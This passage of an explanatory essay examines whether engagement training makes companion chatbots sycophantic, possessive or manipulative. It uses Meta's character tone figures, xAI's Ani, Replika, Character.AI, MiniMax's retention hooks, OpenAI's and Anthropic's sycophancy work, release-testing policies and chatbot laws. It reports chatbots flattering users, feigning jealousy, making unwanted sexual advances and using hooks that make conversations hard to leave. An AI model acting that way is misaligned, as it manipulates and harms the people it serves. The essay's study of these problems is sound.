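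| 4 (May) | 49.7 | 23.4 | 22.5 | 17.0 | – |
| 5 (June) | 54.1 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 29.0 | – |
| 6 (July) | 55.1 | 18.6 | 26.7 | 23.6 | – |
| 7 (July) | 55.6 | – | 26.1 | 22.0 | – |
| 8 (August) | 63.0 | – | 22.7 | 21.5 | – |
| 9 (September) | – | – | 10.3 | 19.8 | 48.8 |
| 12 (November) | – | – | 16.7 | 15.5 | 26.5 |
| 14 (February 2025) | – | – | – | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| 15 (March) | – | – | – | 14.6 | 20.4 |

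The characters became more positive, but figures are reported only through version 8. Figures for preachy tone cover only versions 3 to 6. False refusals also declined, but on user prompts they fell from 48.8% to 20.4%, not from over 20% to under 5% as the main text states.

The emoji claim is harder to believe. The main text gives a 238.5% change in emoji use, with spikes at versions 11 and 12. The detailed figures contain no such spikes, and the percentage exactly matches the increase in the share of replies containing a list, which rose from 3.9% to 13.2%. The team may have mixed up two labels. There are no emoji figures after version 12, so readers can't check whether the later correction worked.

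Most of the measured change in tone also came before the public launch in late July 2024. Until then, the team trained mainly on conversations with staff and contractors, and on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. This earlier drop in preachiness therefore can't have come from training on the public's behaviour after launch. It may still have come from training on the replies annotators found more engaging. But during these months the team was also working to reduce false refusals and had annotators rewrite poor replies, which could have removed lectures directly.

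Positive tone rose most with version 8, from 55.6% to 63.0%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also rose with that version, from 79.5% to 83.2%, nearly matching the 83.6% of the ordinary Llama model of the same size. Meta had publicly released Llama 3.1 on 23 July, between versions 7 and 8. If the team also switched to a newer copy of the underlying model for version 8, that could explain both increases. Nie and colleagues say they built on Llama 3.1 but don't say which copy each version started from.

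Characters became noticeably more cheerful in version 8, but that release also produced no clear rise in engagement, so it gives no reason to think that users came back for the cheerfulness.

Another model rated the tone, and its ratings were not always consistent. For version 6, it rated 18.6% of replies as preachy and 86.7% as free of preachiness, which adds up to 105.3%. A difference of two or three points between versions may therefore not reflect a real change. The rise in positive tone is too large for inconsistent ratings to explain, but more cheerful test prompts could explain it.

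A cheerful tone can be good or bad for the user. "I always answer, don't I?" would probably count as positive in tone, and so would an honest compliment. Nie and colleagues describe their product as a place for entertainment, social connections and wellbeing, but the measures they report for monitoring replies cover formatting, tone, refusals and obedience to instructions. The main text includes no measure of flattery, possessiveness or users' wellbeing, so we can't tell from the paper whether its characters became more or less manipulative.

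The best-documented change is that characters kept more closely to their descriptions. In chats where staff and experts mildly provoked them, violations fell from 26.6% for version 2 to 5.8% for version 8. Whoever writes the description therefore has more influence over the character. If a user creates a jealous boyfriend, a later version will probably play him more faithfully. An outsider who finds more jealousy in later chats would have to check whether the descriptions had changed before blaming the training.

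### Ani, whose jealousy came from her instructions

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Ani, an animated companion in its Grok app. In *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Conger interviewed a user who had told Ani that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations. He said Ani swore at him and expressed jealousy. The app also awarded users points for long conversations, and some users gave feedback to xAI staff in a private group chat.

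Ani's behavior may have come from her written instructions rather than from engagement training, though it looks like a typical result of such training. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report that they obtained the instructions from the code of Grok's website. Ani was told to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", and to shout expletives when she felt jealous. Other companions were told to leave users "wanting more". The reporters also found that Musk was promoting a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot, so engagement training remains a plausible explanation.

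404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found instructions for several characters on the same website. The instructions for one character, a conspiracy theorist, included an order to keep the user engaged by asking follow-up questions.

Ani's instructions are enough to explain the character's jealousy. Training may also have contributed. Former employees say xAI trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, which could have made it more likely to play such a part. A tester could check this by giving Ani's instructions to an older version of Grok. If it behaved much the same, the later training made little difference to this trait.

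The case for blaming training would have seemed strong if nobody had found the instructions. The company wanted users to spend more time in the app, the character was possessive, and users had felt the effects. Only this kind of evidence is available for several other companion apps, because their instructions remain private. Jealousy affects the user the same way whether it came from a training reward or a written instruction. The source matters to the company because it can delete an instruction in a minute, while removing a habit from the weights takes new training.

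### Replika's unwanted advances

Replika's users can vote on its replies, which the company presents as a way to "teach" the companion. A January 2023 Vice report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found dozens of one-star reviews from people who said the app flirted too aggressively or sent unwanted sexual messages. One reviewer claimed to be a minor. Such complaints went back almost two years.

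Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* describes a larger study, of more than 35,000 Google Play Store reviews of Replika. Researchers found hundreds that mentioned unwanted flirting, sexual advances or attempts to manipulate users into paying for upgrades. The reviews document this behaviour well but don't establish how common it is, because most users never write a review and those who feel harassed have more reason to.

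Votes could have caused the advances. If people who wanted romance voted for flirtatious replies, and Replika pooled their votes with everyone else's, training would have made the companion more flirtatious with people who wanted a friend. But there are at least three other explanations:

- Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims* reports that the company trained the chatbot on more than 100 million dialogues from the web, some of which may have been sexual. The company says that it filters out harmful data.
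- Romantic and sexual role-play was available only to subscribers. A company could therefore gain by having the free version hint at what the paid one offered, with or without any training on users' behaviour.
- The underlying model changed. The Times reports that Replika used OpenAI's model in 2020 and that the two companies later parted ways. In 2021, OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

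The complaints that Vice found began in about early 2021, so the timing does not rule out a change of model.

The Drexel study rejects the idea that users can teach Replika to behave, because people reported that its sexual advances continued after they had asked it to stop, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Replika AI chatbot allegedly engages in sexual harassment, including toward minors*. These reports are good evidence that the controls failed those users, but they don't show whether other people's votes had encouraged the advances.

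Luka, Replika's maker, could test the explanations fairly easily. If the advances were meant to sell subscriptions, they should be more common in the free version than in paid accounts running the same model in "friend" mode. If votes caused them, a model trained without votes should make fewer. Outsiders could at least sort the reviews by date and see whether complaints jumped when Replika changed its model or its prices.

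In 2023, Replika blocked new users from having erotic conversations after Italian regulators asked whether minors could access them. Users have compared sudden restrictions on their companions to betrayal or abandonment by a real partner. Replika's change is known to have come from a company decision. A rule or filter can change a companion's behavior overnight, while a habit learned from votes would normally appear only after the company retrains the model.

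Chow (2025), in *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing*, reports on a complaint that technology ethics groups made to the US Federal Trade Commission about Luka, the company behind Replika. The summary in Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) concentrates on Luka's advertising, including unproven claims of therapeutic benefit and testimonials from users who did not exist. If the complaint is right, Luka misled people about what Replika would do for them, but that would not show how Luka trained it.

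### Character.AI's fast-falling characters

In 2024, users on Character.AI's Reddit forum complained that characters fell in love "WAY TOO FAST", became "oddly possessive" or forced themselves on people who had shown no interest in romance. Others complained that the company's filter stopped their characters from kissing or even hugging them. Both groups could be right, because a model may turn every conversation towards romance while a separate filter blocks the result.

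Some users thought the characters' stock phrases came from fan fiction, which would point to pre-training. Others advised people to write better descriptions, edit the replies and let a relationship develop slowly. If that advice works, much of the possessiveness depends on the individual character and conversation. The model can also copy the tone of earlier turns, as Meta's emoji experiment suggested, so a user who plays along with one flirtatious line may get more of them.

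In August 2024, Character.AI was beginning to rely more on other companies' pre-trained models. Complaints from that period that characters had gotten worse could therefore reflect a new base model, a stricter filter or new fine-tuning. The company later reported that users spent more time on the platform after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it did not report any measure of possessiveness or romance, so we can't tell from its results whether the training changed those traits.

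A court ruling upholding Kentucky's allegations about minors' chats would establish only which data the company used. Determining how that data affected its characters would require a separate test. The bankruptcy may make one possible, because old models and training records are among the assets for sale. An investigator with access to them could give successive versions of the model the same character description and count the turns before each outputs a declaration of love.

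### Talkie's "better" models

Long-time users of Talkie often felt new models that MiniMax considered better didn't match their characters' voices, which the company attributes to habit. In its account, MiniMax does not say which traits changed or how the new models' training differed, so the complaints can't show that engagement training made the characters worse.

They don't show that it made the models better, either. MiniMax could test its explanation by giving the old and new models to people who had never met the character. If newcomers preferred the new model and only long-time users rejected it, habit would be the likely reason. If newcomers also disliked it, the company should look for a fault in the model.

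MiniMax has been more open about the character it is aiming for. It tests role-play models for "AI Silence", the fault of not offering a "hook" that invites a reply, and uses the test because its scores correlate closely with live results. Many hooks are harmless, and a character who only answers "yes" is dull. But "I always answer, don't I?" and Ilse's promise of a story tomorrow are also hooks. A model chosen partly for its hooks could become harder to leave even if possessiveness was never rewarded. MiniMax could check for this by comparing how successive versions respond when a user says good night.

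## Setting the conditions for release

If that comparison shows that a new model makes it harder for users to end a conversation, the company still has to decide whether to release it. It could decide based on usage figures, or block any model that fails behaviour tests or that experienced testers reject. It could wait to see whether users are still satisfied months later. It could also keep users' reactions out of training and use the logs only to find faults. New laws limit some of these choices, mostly for products that minors use.

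### Letting live metrics decide

A/B tests show how people use a product, which staff often predict badly. Meta's reward model rated version 12 very highly, but people used it less than version 11. A/B tests also catch slow servers, broken features and dull characters, and they usually produce results within a week.

A bad result is more informative than a good one, though. A fall in use usually means something has gone wrong, although it may only mean that a chatbot character has stopped keeping people up at night. A rise in use may mean the model has become more useful, more flattering or harder to leave, and the figure doesn't show which. It therefore makes sense to delay a release because of a bad result, but not to approve one on a good result alone.

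### Letting tests and testers block a release

Before the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI's safety tests could already block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. After the update failed, the company promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems would all be reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", and rough measurements or testers' judgement would be enough evidence. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to publish known limitations even for small updates.

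It is hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept these promises. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written three months later, found that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not had anyone outside the company verify them. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, which supports the promise of better testing. The promise to block launches is harder to check because there is no public record of models that OpenAI withholds. An auditor would need the test results and testers' notes for each candidate model, including rejected ones.

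A company that adopts such a rule should set its limits before it sees the A/B results. Otherwise, a rise in return visits will make a slightly worse sycophancy score look acceptable.

It should also compare each model with a fixed early version, not only with its predecessor. If the only limit is a 3-point rise in sycophancy per release, ten releases that each add 2 points will all pass, and the last will be 20 points worse than the starting point. A second limit, on the total rise since the early version, prevents this. OpenAI's rollback shows that the previous version can be a poor baseline, since the model it restored was one of those Altman had already called too sycophantic.

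More tests also mean more false alarms. If a company runs 20 independent tests and each wrongly fails 5% of sound models, the share of sound models that fail at least one test is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%.$$

Staff would soon learn to ignore the results. If the company repeats each failed test on new conversations and blocks the release only after a second failure, the share falls to about 5%.

Testers can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, but they may also dislike a model just because it is different. The company can check this by having them compare replies without knowing which model wrote them. If they still dislike the new model's replies, the company can use those replies to build a new test.

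### Waiting for long-term satisfaction

OpenAI blamed the April failure partly on its focus on short-term feedback, so an obvious alternative is to survey people later. If the nurse skips her sister's wedding and regrets it in June, a survey in July can record her regret, which her earlier thumbs-up for "I always answer" could not reflect. By then, the novelty of a new model has also worn off.

But people can be satisfied with something because they have become dependent on it. Suppose the nurse's wellbeing was 60 out of 100 before she installed the app. Three months later it averages 57 on days when she talks to Ilse and 45 on days when she doesn't. If the company asks whether Ilse makes her days better, she can truthfully say yes. The benefit she notices is

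$$w_{\text{with}}-w_{\text{without}}=57-45=12,$$

but she is 3 points below her starting level on days with Ilse and 15 points below it on the other days. If nothing else has changed, the app has made her life worse. A company that trained for the benefit she notices could raise it by making her days without Ilse worse still.

The wording of the question matters. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots' lead in engagement ratings shrank over four weeks, while users grew sadder when conversations ended. Asking users whether they enjoyed a conversation would have given an earlier warning than asking whether they would miss the chatbot.

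Long-term satisfaction is difficult to use as a training reward because, like a return visit, it is weak evidence about any single reply. It is more useful for deciding whether to keep a new model in service, with the old version ready to be restored if later results are bad.

### Using logs only to find faults

A company can also search its logs for failures and write new training examples to correct them, which keeps users' approval out of the reward. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company did this for sycophancy.

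The team sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It used one classifier to find roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It used another to assess whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

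Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because people asked about them much more often than about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total and about a third of the sycophantic ones. In these, Claude would agree, for example, that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or help a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

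Anthropic found that people challenged Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% where they didn't. But six more challenges per hundred conversations, each raising the chance of sycophancy by 9 points, would add only about half a point to the overall rate. Unless challenges have a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, most of the gap in sycophancy between relationships and other subjects must come from something else, such as one-sided stories.

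The team wrote artificial scenarios based on both patterns, in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which older models had been sycophantic. The new models read the start of each conversation as if they had written the earlier replies, which made it harder for them to change course.

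Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new examples contributed, because much else changed between the two models. Another company that copies this test should have both models write fresh replies, because even the old model will do better on a second attempt at conversations chosen for its failures. Comparing the new model's replies with the logged ones would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

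This approach keeps users' taste for flattery from influencing the reward, but someone still has to decide what counts as a fault. A company whose guidelines list retention as a goal could search its logs for characters that let users leave too easily and "correct" them. The grader can also miss the same faults as the chatbot. And a company that ignored feedback altogether would lose useful corrections, such as a user pointing out that the chatbot has mixed up her sister and her mother. A reasonable compromise is for staff to use complaints to find possible faults, but grade the repairs by other standards.

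### What the law reaches

Laws on companion chatbots mostly require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Companies can do both without changing what they reward in training. Some newer laws also limit how a chatbot may encourage users to depend on it.

| Law | Start | Disclosure or crisis duties | Limits on encouraging dependence | Reach into training |
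|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | In force | Both | None | None |
| California, SB 243 | In force | Both | Break reminders for minors | None |
| California, Adam's Law | Main duties from July 2027 | Both | For minors | Limits on using minors' data |
| Washington | 2027 | Both | For minors | None directly |
| Colorado | 2027 | Both | For minors | Possibly |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Both | For minors | None directly |
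| China | In force | Both | For all users | Design and data rules |
| EU AI Act | In force | Disclosure | Only for seriously harmful manipulation | None directly |

StateScoop reported that California's first law, SB 243, would originally have required companies to avoid addictive tricks and unpredictable rewards. Legislators removed this requirement before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in 2025. According to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, several advocacy groups withdrew their support because they thought the bill had become too weak.

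Newsom signed a second law in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies from July 2027 to assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce any they find.

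It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering minors excessively, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging them from taking breaks. If Ilse wrote "I always answer, don't I?" to a 15-year-old, that would probably count as encouraging reliance. A company that doesn't determine users' ages has to give everyone these protections. The law doesn't forbid training a model with rewards for return visits, but doing so may make it harder for the company to comply.

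The law's limits on using minors' data and its audit requirement are weaker than they look. Companies may use minors' personal information to "provide or maintain" a service the minor requested, and it is unclear whether this includes training the next model. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million, probably including most specialised companion app makers, are exempt until 2032. The law also repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, apparently six months before their replacements start.

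*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws in twelve US states. Colorado's law will require reasonable measures against "formulating, structuring, or optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence" when the user is a minor. "Optimizing" could cover training or only the way a chatbot composes a reply. A company's testing and monitoring of its safeguards would be a factor under the state's proposed rules, so records of release tests could become evidence.

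Connecticut will forbid companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Read literally, this standard requires more than any test can show, since no number of harmless conversations proves that a model can't produce a harmful reply. Washington will require measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. The National Law Review lists excessive praise and prompts to come back for more support as examples.

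China has the most direct ban on designs that create dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes measures in force since 15 July 2026. Providers may not design services to replace real social contact or induce addiction, and may not prolong a conversation to stop users from leaving. They must carry out a safety assessment before launch and after a significant technical change. They also need separate consent to train on sensitive personal information in chats. A goal like MiniMax's, to retain users by deepening their emotional connection, could be hard to defend under these rules.

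The highest fine under the Chinese rules is only about $30,000. Oregon's law will let people sue for $1,000 per violation from January 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), so thirty violations there would cost a provider as much. But Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must check the service's safety assessment before listing it.

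The EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose that users are talking to AI. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) discusses this requirement in connection with companion apps. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. This ban could apply to a chatbot that talks users out of medical treatment, but it would be much harder to apply to one that keeps them talking for another half hour.

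The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has asked chatbot companies about engagement but has not yet limited it. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*. It also asked how they use personal information from conversations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that such inquiries usually end in a staff report, often years later. In June 2026 the report was still pending, and the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, signalled to MLex (2026) that the agency would be cautious about enforcement at first.

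### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose the company behind Ilse has trained a new model on its logs and tested it on users for two weeks. Return visits are up 4%. The share of sycophantic replies has risen from 12% to 18% in a test of 500 conversations per model. Testers feel uneasy but can't explain why. Average wellbeing has not changed among the 2,000 people in each group who answered a questionnaire.

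| Policy | Decision |
|---|---|
| Live metrics decide | Release |
| Behaviour tests can block, with a limit of 3 points | Block |
| Testers can block | Hold the model and find out which replies bother them |
| Long-term satisfaction decides | Continue the trial for three months |
| Logs serve only to find faults | Examine the sycophantic replies, retrain and test again |
| Adam's Law, if minors use the app | Assess and reduce the risks to minors before release |

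The 6-point rise is probably real, since its margin of error is about 4.4 points. The wellbeing result is less reassuring than it looks, because its margin of error is about 0.06 standard deviations. If the new model lowered the wellbeing of 5% of users by half a standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations, which is almost certainly too small a change to detect with the questionnaire.

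More testing is worth paying for only if the result could change the decision. Say the company sees a 30% chance that the model would seriously harm some users. It values a good release at 100 units and a harmful one at −300, so releasing now has an expected value of

$$0.7\times100-0.3\times300=-20.$$

Holding the model back is worth zero, so that is the better choice. Now suppose a further test would catch 80% of harmful models and wrongly stop 10% of good ones. Releasing only if the model passes has an expected value of

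$$0.7\times0.9\times100-0.3\times0.2\times300=45.$$

The company should therefore be willing to spend up to 45 units on the test, including the cost of delay. A more optimistic team that put the risk at 20% would, without the test, release the model now for an expected value of 20. Running the same test first would raise that to 60. Two more weeks of counting return visits would be worth almost nothing to either team, because a helpful model and a clingy one could both keep the figure at 4%.

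The easiest useful step is to break down the sycophancy results by subject, as Anthropic did, and also by type of user. If relationship conversations made up 12% of the test and accounted for the entire rise, sycophancy in those conversations would have increased by 50 points. The company would then know enough to block the model and retrain it. If the rise came mostly from the model overpraising limericks, the case for release would be much stronger.

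If the breakdown is inconclusive, the company should run a month-long trial with its heaviest users. Suppose these users are 5% of the total and only their wellbeing falls, by half a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the company would need about 25,000 people per group if it sampled from all its users, but about 63 per group if it sampled just the heavy ones. It should recruit several hundred, since the real effect may be smaller and some people will drop out. These are the people the model is most likely to hurt, so the company should get their consent and stop the trial early if their wellbeing drops.
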